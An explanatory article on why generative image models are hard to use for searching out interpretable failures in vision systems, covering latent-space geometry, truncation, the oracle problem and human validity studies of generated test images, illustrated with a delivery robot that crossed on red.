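# Why generative models of images are hard to use for interpretable failure search in robustness evaluation

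## What is failure search, and why run it through an image generator?

Failure search is a way of testing software by deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail, instead of drawing inputs at random and waiting for a failure. For a system that works from camera images, the tester needs a supply of images to search. Since the late 2010s, researchers have produced these images with generative models, neural networks that turn a list of numbers into an image. The tester searches over the numbers and looks at the resulting images.

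Suppose a company wants to release a delivery robot that navigates by camera. At each pedestrian crossing, a neural network takes the current camera frame and outputs "go" or "wait". This network is the system under test. The robot is an embodied system, meaning that it acts in the physical world based on what its sensors detect. A failure is a violation of a rule the engineers set beforehand, such as never entering a crossing on red.

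Robots do break that rule. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked so sharply that standing passengers fell, according to the city transport company's account in Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the robot's operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. A good test before release would have had some chance of finding that combination.

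### What the tester wants to know

The company might want any of three things. It may want any failure, as proof that the controller isn't ready. It may want to know the conditions under which failures happen, so that somebody can retrain the controller or keep the robots away from certain junctions. Or it may want a failure rate, the fraction of crossings in which the robot will roll out on red.

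For the first and last of these, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a standard formulation. Write $x$ for whatever the tester can vary in the environment, $f(x)$ for the behavior that results, and $\psi$ for the safety rule. Finding any failure, which they call falsification, means finding an $x$ for which $f(x)$ breaks $\psi$. The failure rate is

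$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

the average, over inputs drawn from a distribution $p$, of a number that is 1 when the robot fails and 0 when it doesn't.

Their remaining task is to find the most likely failure, the $x$ with the highest $p(x)$ among all failures. This yields only one image, so a company that has it still doesn't know whether the advertisement or the darkness caused the failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure rate directly, because a method that does this also collects failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely one. But if a search finds fifty failures, that doesn't show how often failures happen, because the search was looking for them.

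$P_{\text{fail}}$ also has no value until we specify $p$. The operating distribution is the distribution of inputs the robot will meet in use, and the test-input distribution is the one the test pictures come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controller fails at half of all night crossings with a lit advertisement behind the signal, and nowhere else. If one crossing in a thousand looks like that in the city, the robot fails once in 2,000 crossings. If a fifth of the test pictures look like that, the test shows one failure in ten. Both rates are correct for the same controller, and they differ because the distributions differ.

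### Why not search the pixels?

A camera frame is an array of numbers, so a program could change the pixel values until the controller outputs "go" on red. But the resulting image could easily look like television static, because nearly all possible images do. Even for the small greyscale images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels each allow about $10^{1888}$ different images.

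*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compares searching over pixels with searching over the numbers that go into an image generator. Each search made step-by-step adjustments, the first starting from random pixels, until a digit classifier reached a chosen level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on training data. The two searches ended with similar scores, but only the generator search produced something that looked like a digit. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found the same problem with pixel search for agents that play video games. When they optimized the frames directly, they got images far from any real state of the game, even with blurring, random jitter and the other usual remedies.

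Static counts as a failure if falsification is the only aim, but it doesn't help the robot's maker, because no street will ever look like that.

The common way around this is to start from a real photograph and change it very slightly. This helps with the oracle problem, which is that somebody has to know the right answer for each test image. A photograph of a red light with faint noise is still a photograph of a red light. But as Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, such a search stays close to its starting photographs, and the corruptions it finds seldom occur in the field unless the camera malfunctions. They consider the technique more relevant to security, where an attacker might craft the noise on purpose. For the delivery robot, slight noise can't turn day into night or put an advertisement behind the signal,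 and a list of three thousand slightly brightened pixels doesn't describe a condition like these.

A tester could also build the scene by hand, with explicit settings for the sun, the signal and the traffic, and search those settings for failures. DeepJanus, one of the tools that Riccio and Tonella compared, similarly represents digits as adjustable curves. Riccio and Tonella found no workable equivalent for the complex photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, so they left DeepJanus out of that part of their study. A learned generator is attractive because nobody has to define the settings by hand.

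### From a list of numbers to a picture

A generator $G$ is a trained network that takes a list of numbers $z$, called the latent, and returns an image $G(z)$. The latent space is the set of all such lists. In training and ordinary use, the latents are drawn from a simple distribution called the latent prior, usually the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, in which the numbers are independent with mean zero and variance one. A generator trained on street scenes returns a new street scene for each new draw of $z$. Small changes in $z$ tend to change the content of the image slightly, such as by thickening a stroke or darkening the sky, which makes the space worth searching. Many generators also accept a condition, such as a class or a text, so a tester can request a crossing with a red signal.

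Five types of generator matter here, and they differ in what there is to search.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into the means and variances of a Gaussian over the latent $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of $z$. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the encoder's Gaussians close to the prior. The tester searches over $z$, the decoder's input, and can start from a real photograph by using the encoder to get its latent.

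In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The search runs over $z$ or, in the StyleGAN family, over an intermediate list $w$ that the generator computes from $z$. Testers can make the images more realistic but less varied by pulling $w$ toward its average $\bar{w}$, using $w' = \bar{w} + \tau(w - \bar{w})$ with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured this trade-off on MNIST in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. At $\tau = 1$, which leaves $w$ unchanged, human reviewers accepted 11 of 25 search results as plausible digits. At $\tau = 0.6$ they accepted 20, but the average perceptual distance between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

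A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps, so every image has exactly one latent, and $z$ holds as many numbers as the image has pixel values. In return the tester gets an exact density,

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant accounts for how far the map stretches or squeezes space around $x$. A search over $z$ can weigh each candidate by its probability under the model, though the space is no smaller than pixel space.

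Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it over many steps, often guided by a text prompt. The latent is the starting noise, plus any fresh noise the sampler adds along the way, and it is as large as the image or a compressed version of it. A tester can search the noise, the numerical encoding of the text, or both. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) states that diffusion latents offer substantially better fidelity and stability than VAE and GAN latents. It also states that GIFTBench, an existing tool that perturbs diffusion latents, gives the tester little control over which test case it produces.

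World models generate video by predicting the next frames from past frames and the robot's latest action. This lets a test run in closed loop, so if the robot turns left, the next frame shows the street from its new position. The tester can search over the opening frame, the noise behind each prediction, or text that describes the scene. The number of variables to search over grows with every second of video.

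### The search as an optimization

Let $h$ be the controller and $S$ a failure score, a number that rises as the controller's output comes closer to breaking the rule. Failure search through a generator is then the problem

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; S\big(h(G(z))\big).$$

Corso and colleagues frame the same problem in reverse, as minimizing a cost, and count a run as a failure once the cost drops below a threshold. For collisions, a common cost is the miss distance, which is how close two vehicles come to each other. A graded score like this is much easier to search with than a yes-or-no result because it separates near misses from uneventful runs.

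The loop could go as follows for the delivery robot, again with invented numbers. The tester asks for a night crossing with a red signal and samples a $z$ from the prior. The generator renders the frame. The controller runs on it and assigns "go" a probability of 0.03, which serves as the score. The search program adds a little random noise to one of the numbers in $z$ and renders again. The score rises to 0.05, so the program keeps the change. If the score had dropped, it would have gone back to the old $z$. After a few hundred rounds the score passes 0.5, the controller's command changes to "go", and the program stores the current $z$ and its frame as a failure.

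This method, called hill climbing, requires no knowledge of the controller's internals. A tester with access to both networks can instead compute the gradient of the score with respect to $z$, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and move $z$ in that direction.

Nothing in the formula holds $z$ to the region from which the generator's training latents came. Testers therefore often subtract a penalty and maximize

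$$S\big(h(G(z))\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z \rVert^{2}.$$

The penalty on improbable latents comes from the prior, whose log-density is $-\lVert z \rVert^{2}/2$ plus a constant, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the score. The penalty is crude because it favors the origin, where the density peaks, while in high dimensions nearly all samples fall in a shell away from the origin (the typical set).

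### Two early examples

SINVAD, the 2020 method of Kang and colleagues, is by now history, but it shows the whole procedure in a small space. For MNIST they used a VAE with 400 latent numbers. Besides hill climbing they ran a genetic algorithm, which starts from a real digit $i_0$, encodes it, and makes a population by adding Gaussian noise to its latent. Each member $i$ then gets the fitness

$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the classifier's answer is the same as for } i_0,\\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

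where $E$ is the encoder. Lower is better, so the algorithm rejects every image that leaves the answer unchanged and prefers, among the rest, those nearest the original. The survivors swap parts of their latents, pick up small mutations and go into the next round. One image that came out looks somewhat like a 4 and somewhat like a 9. That's a fine specimen of the boundary between two classes. As proof that the classifier is wrong it's worth little, because a person can't name the right answer either.

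Counting successes gave better evidence for the method. The researchers deliberately mixed up some of the training labels of two classes, then aimed the search at a chosen wrong class and recorded how often it got there. A later and larger study, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024), found that at mixing levels of up to 0.1, the search's success rate on MNIST had a correlation of 0.877 with the amount of mislabeling, compared with 0.525 for the ordinary test error. So latent search can expose a weak pair of classes early, even if the individual images aren't fair tests of the classifier.

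The 2019 work of Rupprecht and colleagues is closer to robotics. They tested agents that had learned by trial and error to play Atari games or drive in a simulator. They trained a VAE-like generator with 100 latent numbers on 10,000 frames of an agent's own play. An ordinary VAE smooths away small objects, such as the ball in *Pong*, so an agent that scored 14 on real frames scored −8 when it played from the VAE's reconstructions. The researchers weighted the training toward pixels that influenced the agent's choices and penalized reconstructions that changed its outputs. This restored the score of 14 in *Pong*, but in *Q\*bert* the agent scored only 31, compared with 64 on real frames.

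Using the generator, they searched for latents that met a target, such as a state in which even the best action had a low expected reward, and added a penalty for leaving the Gaussian prior. In *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine must surface for air, they searched for frames in which the agent valued a given action highly. For every action, the search produced frames with a nearly empty oxygen meter, even though "up" is the only sensible action at that point. They then watched the agent play and found that it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

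The driving experiment used maps of labeled regions in place of photographs. The agent had trained among pedestrians who never stepped out in front of a car. The states it rated worst contained other cars and red lights, but none showed it about to hit a person. When it was placed among pedestrians who stared at their phones, it ran them over. The researchers had planted this flaw themselves, so *Seaquest* is the stronger case. In both experiments, a person noticed a pattern in a few generated pictures and then confirmed it by running the agent in the original game or simulator. That confirmation provides most of the evidence.

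Researchers still search latent spaces for failures. For instance, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces a long iterative search with a single move from a starting image's latent toward the latent of an image from another class.

### What a generated failure has to satisfy

All these methods produce images on which a system failed. These images must meet three requirements to be useful to the delivery robot's maker.

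The first is that the image be realistic and correctly labeled. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. Kang and colleagues call an image realistic if a reasonable person would take it for a natural member of the dataset. For the robot, that means a frame its camera could have recorded. An image can be valid without being realistic, such as a street with an unmistakable red light and melted buildings. The melted buildings are an artifact, meaning a defect introduced by the generator. An image is label-preserving if its correct answer is still the one the tester assumed. If the search turns the red signal green, the program logs a failure even though the controller rightly outputs "go" and the frame may look perfect. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that with diffusion models,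 nearly half of the valid failure images for the class "teddy bear" had lost their original label, while for "pizza" more than 86 percent had kept it.

People must also be able to describe the failure. When Starship explained the Tallinn crossing, it named things that people can look for at other junctions, and The Machine Record reports that the company routed its robots away from the crossing while it investigated. People can't read such a description off a latent of 400 numbers. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2026) tries to produce one by changing individual latent features and having a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, name what changed.

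Last, a rate has to mean something outside the generator. Drawing latents from the prior and counting failures estimates

$$P_G = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{h(G(z)) \text{ fails}\}\big],$$

which is a failure rate under the generator's distribution of pictures. Counting failures among the latents that a search visited doesn't estimate even that, unless the tester corrects for the search's preferences, as importance sampling does. The company needs the rate under the operating distribution, and a generator takes its proportions from its training set. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few members of some ethnic group, from which a VAE will rarely produce such faces. Lit advertisements behind a signal at night would be just as rare in the robot's test if the training photographs held few of them, however many there are in Tallinn.

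## Why does the search turn up unrealistic images?

A generator learns to make images from latents drawn at random from the prior. A failure search instead picks latents by their failure score, and it often reaches latents unlike those used in training. This explains many of the unrealistic images, but some random draws also produce them, and a failure search tends to keep those.

### Where random latents lie

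Take a generator with 512 latent numbers, a common size for a GAN, each drawn independently with mean zero and variance one. The square of such a number has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length of the whole list therefore has mean 512 and variance 1,024, which is a standard deviation of 32. The length itself, called the norm, is close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, with a spread of about

$$\frac{32}{2 \times 22.6} \approx 0.7.$$

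More than 99 percent of draws have a norm between 20.5 and 24.7, so they lie in a thin shell around the origin. This shell is approximately the typical set.

The density is highest at the origin, about $10^{111}$ times its value at an ordinary draw. In practice, though, no draw will land near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. For example, a thin layer at norm 11.3 has about $10^{83}$ times the density of an equally thin layer at norm 22.6, but its volume is about $10^{154}$ times smaller. A draw is therefore some $10^{70}$ times less likely to land in the inner layer.

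So random sampling never produces the latent with the highest prior density. A tester who searches for the most likely failure by maximizing prior density among failures will get the one nearest the origin, where the generator has had no training.

### How a search leaves the shell

Suppose the failure score rises steadily along one direction in latent space, and let $u$ be the latent's coordinate in that direction. In random draws, $u$ follows a standard Gaussian, so it is nearly always between −3 and 3, and the largest value in a hundred million draws would be about 5.6. An optimizer that follows the score keeps increasing $u$. When $u$ reaches 20, the latent's norm is about $\sqrt{512 + 20^2} \approx 30$, more than ten standard deviations outside the shell.

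The usual penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$, doesn't reliably prevent this. If the score rises by $g$ per unit of distance, the penalized optimum lies at distance $g/\lambda$ from the origin. That distance equals the shell's radius of 22.6 only if the tester happens to choose $\lambda = g/22.6$. A smaller $\lambda$ puts the optimum outside the shell, and a larger one puts it inside. Real scores don't rise at a constant rate, but the penalty formula still doesn't include the shell's radius.

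Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, ran into the problem on a different task, finding the latent that reproduces a given image. Unconstrained optimization ended in regions of low likelihood, and the resulting images looked unrealistic. They therefore required the norm to stay at or below $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ latent numbers. (They also state that the variance of the norm goes to zero as $d$ grows. In fact the spread stays near 0.7 and shrinks only relative to the norm.)

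In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) searched for latents that make a text-to-image diffusion model fail, so the generator was itself the system under test. They prompted the model for a common object, as in "a photo of a cat", and changed the latent until a group of classifiers no longer detected the object. With ordinary gradient search on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 75.0 percent of the failures came from latents that a statistical test rejected as Gaussian samples. Their own method reduced this to 12.7 percent.

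A search can also end up inside the shell. In the 512-number example, the average of two independent latents has a norm of about 16, nine standard deviations below the typical norm. A search for a class boundary that moves in a straight line between two latents passes through this region. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using pairs of photographs from the same class. A separate classifier recognized the class in 3.92 percent of the images generated along straight lines, compared with 64.6 percent along curved paths that kept the norm roughly constant.

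### Why the right norm isn't enough

The obvious repair is to hold the norm at its usual value. One way is to replace the old penalty with the negative log-density of the norm itself,

$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{2} - (d-1)\log \lVert z \rVert,$$

which is smallest at $\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{d-1}$, or about 22.6 for 512 numbers. This does keep the search near the shell. But a point on the shell can still be far from anything in the generator's training. In the straight-line example, the highest score on the shell is at $u = 22.6$, with every other coordinate at zero. The norm is perfect, and the one quantity that the score depends on is four times larger than it would be in the most extreme of a hundred million draws.

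Bodin and colleagues showed the same thing with a simpler latent. They gave every entry the same value, scaled the latent to the most likely norm, and tried it in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model produced a plausible image. When they rescaled real Gaussian samples to exactly that norm, the images stayed realistic. The all-zero latent, which has the highest density, also failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1. So a tester can't use either density or norm to predict whether a latent will work.

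One recommended filter is to test whether all the entries of a latent, taken together, follow a normal distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the entries with a Gaussian, rejected every kind of defective latent it was tried on, while a check of the norm missed most of them. The test is a much better filter, but it ignores the order of the entries, so it would pass a genuine sample whose entries had been sorted from smallest to largest.

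The order of the numbers in a diffusion latent matters because they are laid out like an image. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) started from a checkerboard latent for FLUX, a text-to-image model with 65,536 latent numbers, and tried several penalties to push it toward a Gaussian sample. With a norm penalty, the checkerboard remained after 10,000 steps. Their own penalty, which also measures how the latent's energy is spread over frequencies and so detects repeating patterns, produced a clean image. They caution that a low value of this penalty still doesn't guarantee a Gaussian latent.

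*ORIGEN* (2025) points out that gradient ascent on a score, even with a norm penalty, can drift far from the original latent distribution or stop at a local peak where the score isn't high. A tester might then get an odd image that isn't even a strong failure.

### Bad pictures from ordinary latents

At least in older generators, some latents in the typical set produce defective images, so staying in that set does not fully solve the problem. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, studied faces from StyleGAN. They found that a simple transformation made the distribution of the intermediate latent $w$ close to Gaussian, and that the latents behind defective faces had unusually large values along the main directions of variation. These latents were still legitimate samples from the tails of the Gaussian. Random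 sampling occasionally produces them, so there is no good reason for an outlier test to reject them.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues mapped regions of latent space where diffusion models produce distorted images. The models they searched are now old, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but few studies have looked at the question so directly. They found latents that passed the normality checks but still gave images in which no cat was recognizable. They then widened a box around each latent until the latents in it became outliers or the images were no longer distorted. Every sample from inside the box gave a similar distortion, even under different text prompts. They concluded that parts of the latent space are badly structured.

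Liu and colleagues point out that each of those boxes has a non-zero probability under the prior, but this is weak evidence because the same is true of any box. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 36,864 latent numbers by Bodin and colleagues' count. A box covering 90 percent of the probability for each number would contain a random draw only about once in $10^{1687}$ tries. The normality check is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues relied largely on the Shapiro–Wilk test, and Bodin and colleagues later found that several kinds of defective latent pass this test at such sizes. The firmer evidence is that distorted images of this sort also appeared under plain random sampling, where the latents don't need to be tested.

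Image generators have improved a lot since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 text-to-image models from 1 to 10, and GPT Image 1 received 5.20 for quality while GPT Image 2 received 9.48. But the choice of random latent still matters in recent models. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a "seed lottery", in which changing only the random seed can greatly alter visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that with some starting noises the image drifts away from the prompt even under strong guidance, while with others it follows the prompt under weak guidance.

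Current image generators also still produce visible defects. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) assembled 475 images with conspicuous artifacts from systems such as Midjourney and FLUX.2 [klein]. The Midjourney defects were mostly in hands and limbs. Newer models don't always produce fewer artifacts. In the artifact benchmark of *MagicMirror* (2025), FLUX.1-dev did better than the more recent Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image.

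It is harder to say how often a current generator produces a broken picture in ordinary use. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) lists five collections in which 65 to 71 percent of the images contain artifacts, but these collections were built to train and test artifact detectors, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary output. None of this establishes that bad latents in a 2026 model form connected regions like those of 2023. Even a small rate of scattered bad latents, though, is enough to cause trouble for failure search.

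### Why a search keeps the broken pictures

Suppose that 1 percent of a generator's street scenes are unrealistic, and that the delivery robot's controller fails on half of those and on 0.1 percent of the realistic ones. In 100,000 random scenes, the 1,000 unrealistic ones would cause 500 failures and the 99,000 realistic ones would cause 99. Unrealistic scenes would therefore cause about five in six failures, despite being only 1 percent of the scenes.

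In general, if a share $b$ of the pictures is broken and the system fails at rate $f_b$ on broken pictures and $f_s$ on sound ones, the share of artifacts among the failures is

$$\frac{b f_b}{b f_b + (1-b) f_s}.$$

Artifacts make up a larger share of the failures when the controller is better. If engineers cut the controller's failure rate on sound scenes tenfold, there are still 500 artifact failures but only about ten genuine ones, so artifacts make up 98 percent. A better generator reduces this share. With a tenth as many broken scenes and the original controller, it falls to a third, which still means a lot of wasted inspection even though the generator gets 999 pictures in 1,000 right.

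It is reasonable to assume that distorted images often cause failures, because a classifier has to output a label even when the image shows nothing. Liu and colleagues could steer their search toward distorted images that two image classifiers, one of them trained for robustness, assigned to a chosen class with high confidence. People couldn't make out any object in these images. One had a white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians.

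A stronger search than the random sampling in the example so far usually returns a larger share of artifacts, because it selects for high scores and not just for failures. Suppose the tester now keeps only scenes on which the controller gives "go" a probability above 0.9, instead of 0.5 as before. Perhaps half of the artifact failures exceed this threshold but only a tenth of the genuine ones do, since sound scenes resemble the controller's training data and seldom produce such extreme outputs. Then 250 artifacts remain alongside about ten genuine failures, and the artifact share rises from 83 to 96 percent. This increase depends on the assumption that genuine failures seldom get extreme scores. If the controller has a real blind spot and is confidently wrong there, raising the threshold may not increase the artifact share.

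A search that raises its score step by step adds to the problem, because each step can move it farther from the latents on which the generator was trained. Hwang and colleagues showed this over 500 steps of optimization on FLUX. They maximized an automatic score for visual appeal and tracked two other quality measures that the search didn't use. Without any penalty, the target score kept rising while the other two steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like defects. With the penalty on patterns as well as on size, all three measures improved. Their search targeted visual appeal, but a search for failures has the same form, and a failure score gives even less reason to expect a realistic picture.

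Constraining the search to latents near the typical set is worthwhile, and StressDream, a failure search for video world models, also does this. But some latents inside the set still produce unrealistic images, and the constraint can't exclude them.

### What truncation fixes, and what it costs

For GANs, the usual remedy is truncation, which pulls $w$ toward its average, as described earlier. At $\psi = 0.6$ (the factor earlier written $\tau$), each latent keeps 60 percent of its distance from the average. StyleGAN's images near the average are good, so truncation removes many defects.

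Merabishvili and colleagues repeated their MNIST test on Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles), using StyleGAN2 generators throughout. For each starting latent, the program found the closest rival classes according to the classifier. It then blended in part of a rival's latent and searched for the smallest blend that changed the classifier's prediction. After automatic similarity checks, two assessors judged whether each changed image was a valid example of its original class. Each setting had a quota of 25 images.

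| Dataset | $\psi$ | Accepted by assessors, of 25 | Average perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Starting latents used | Accepted per 100 starting latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 504 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 455 | 4.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1.0 | 23 | 0.240 | 431 | 5.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 392 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 13 | 0.424 | 275 | 4.7 |
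| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 158 | 10.8 |

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images are, so a lower average means less variety among the accepted images. On MNIST, truncation nearly doubled the number of valid images but reduced variety by about a fifth. On CIFAR-10, which is closer to what a camera sees, the gain was four images out of 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fashion MNIST had almost no room for improvement and lost nearly a third of its variety.

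The last column gives the number of accepted images divided by the number of starting latents, such as 11/504 for MNIST without truncation. The paper calls this the "fault rate" but defines that term in the text as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong. The rise on CIFAR-10 from 4.7 to 10.8 therefore means that the tester used fewer starting latents per valid failure, not that the classifier failed more often on truncated images.

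Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers $\psi$ for one starting latent at a time and only as far as necessary. On MNIST this gave 15 valid images from 161 starting latents, with an LPIPS of 0.252, which indicates more variety than without truncation. On CIFAR-10 it gave 13 from 255, practically the same as without truncation, so although the idea is sensible, the evidence for it comes from the easier datasets.

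Truncation also doesn't carry over directly to diffusion models. The average diffusion latent is zero, so truncation would shrink latents toward zero, and Bodin and colleagues found that the zero latent fails. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that the strength of text guidance could serve a similar purpose in diffusion models, but leave that to future work.

The larger drawback of truncation is that it reduces variety. When Wulff and Torralba truncated StyleGAN's faces, virtually all the artifacts disappeared, but the faces also became much less varied: they turned toward the camera, the lighting became flat, facial hair grew rarer and skin became lighter. Truncating generated street scenes would similarly favor average streets in average light, and the delivery robot's maker already has plenty of photographs of such scenes.

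Truncation can make dangerous scenes much rarer in the search. Suppose one direction in $w$ controls how dark and cluttered the scene is, with Gaussian values, and the dangerous crossings lie more than three standard deviations out. Without truncation, about one random scene in 740 qualifies. At $\psi = 0.6$, a scene must start more than five standard deviations out to end up beyond three, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Formal proofs about a camera-guided aircraft on a runway have a similar limit when they restrict the latent range, because they then cover only the images within that range.

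Wulff and Torralba proposed a gentler correction that compresses only the unusually large components of a latent. It preserved more variety than truncation at the same FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones as a group. But rare scenes can lie in the tails along with the artifacts, and a rule based only on component size compresses both. FID doesn't separate them either. Wulff and Torralba note that it couldn't distinguish real makeup from the generator's failed attempts to draw makeup.

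## When is a generated failure a genuine one?

A generator produces an image without the correct answer for it, so the tester still has to determine that answer, which is known as the oracle problem. Searching through latent space makes this harder than usual because the search can change what the image shows.

Suppose the tester wants 5s that a digit classifier $h$ misreads. The program starts from an image of a 5, changes the latent $z$, and logs a failure as soon as

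$$h(G(z)) \neq 5.$$

A genuine failure has to meet a different condition,

$$h(G(z)) \neq y(G(z)),$$

where $y(x)$ is the label that a careful person would give to image $x$. The two conditions agree only while the picture still shows a 5. If the search closes the lower loop of the digit, the picture becomes a 6, the classifier correctly answers "6", and the program logs a failure. Against a perfect classifier, every logged failure would be of this kind or would show no digit at all.

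In an early experiment, Riccio and Tonella found that failure images are more often invalid when the classifier under test is good, as expected from the earlier arithmetic for artifacts.

### What people see in the logged failures

Riccio and Tonella posted their study in December 2022, before testers had begun to use diffusion models in this way, so its tools are now dated. They ran five tools on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and ImageNet. DeepXplore changes pixels with patches and brightness shifts, and DLFuzz does so with faint noise. SINVAD changes a generator's latent, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus redraws digits as curves.

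Each tool had to make a classifier misclassify images of one class, "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet, and produced 100 images per digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. The researchers recruited 220 people online, and two of them looked at each image and either named its class or rejected it as invalid. The researchers did not count images on which the two disagreed about validity.

| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
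|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

In each cell, the number before the slash is the percentage of images that people accepted as valid. The number after it is the percentage of those valid images that still showed the original class.

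SINVAD's house numbers are the clearest example. A tester who relied on the log would have reported all 100 images as failures. The assessors agreed on 74 of them and accepted 67 of those 74, or 90 percent. Only about six of the 67, or 9 percent, still showed a 5. Most of the others looked like ordinary house numbers with a different digit.

The true number may be somewhat higher than six. The classifier may still be wrong about an image that has lost its label, for example by reading a picture that has become a 1 as a 7, and the published percentages don't separate such cases. Some of the lost labels are probably misreadings by the assessors. DLFuzz's faint noise shouldn't turn a 5 into anything else, yet people saw another digit in half of its valid house numbers. These images are only 32 pixels square and often include parts of neighboring digits. Testing the same people on unmodified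 photographs would have shown how often they misread them. Still, 9 percent is far below DLFuzz's 50 percent.

The ImageNet figure for SINVAD is much weaker evidence. The assessors disagreed on half of the 20 images, so the 60 percent is six valid images out of the ten they agreed on. Counting all the disputed images as invalid would lower the figure to 30 percent, and counting them all as valid would raise it to 80 percent. The disagreement is still informative, because the assessors agreed on every ImageNet image from the other three tools.

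Feature Perturbations used the same ImageNet generator as SINVAD, and people accepted all 20 of its pictures as pizzas. Riccio and Tonella attribute the difference to Feature Perturbations keeping the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, which SINVAD doesn't do. But on house numbers, more than half of the images from Feature Perturbations still didn't keep their original label. A 5 can turn into a 6 while the internal values stay within that range, because the generator learned to draw both. The study covers only one class per dataset, so it can't show whether 5s are unusually easy to transform.

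### Better generators, same problem

The older tools differed in both search method and generator, so it is hard to tell which caused their problems. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, first posted in December 2024, avoided this by running the same genetic algorithm on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on each dataset). The algorithm kept latents within the range seen for each generator and stopped at the first misclassification. Each generator got 100 starting images per task, and the search used only those the classifier classified correctly. Two people then judged each result, and 364 people took part in total.

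The table gives results for the larger of the two step sizes. Each cell shows the number of logged failures, then how many of these both assessors accepted as valid, then how many of the valid ones kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
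| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

About one in three of the logged failures (363 of 1,104) were valid and kept their label. The share ranged from 4 in 95 for diffusion on house numbers to 63 in 73 for diffusion on pizza. The diffusion model did best on color photographs of objects and worst on small images of digits, so a tester can't assume that the most advanced generator gives the most trustworthy failures.

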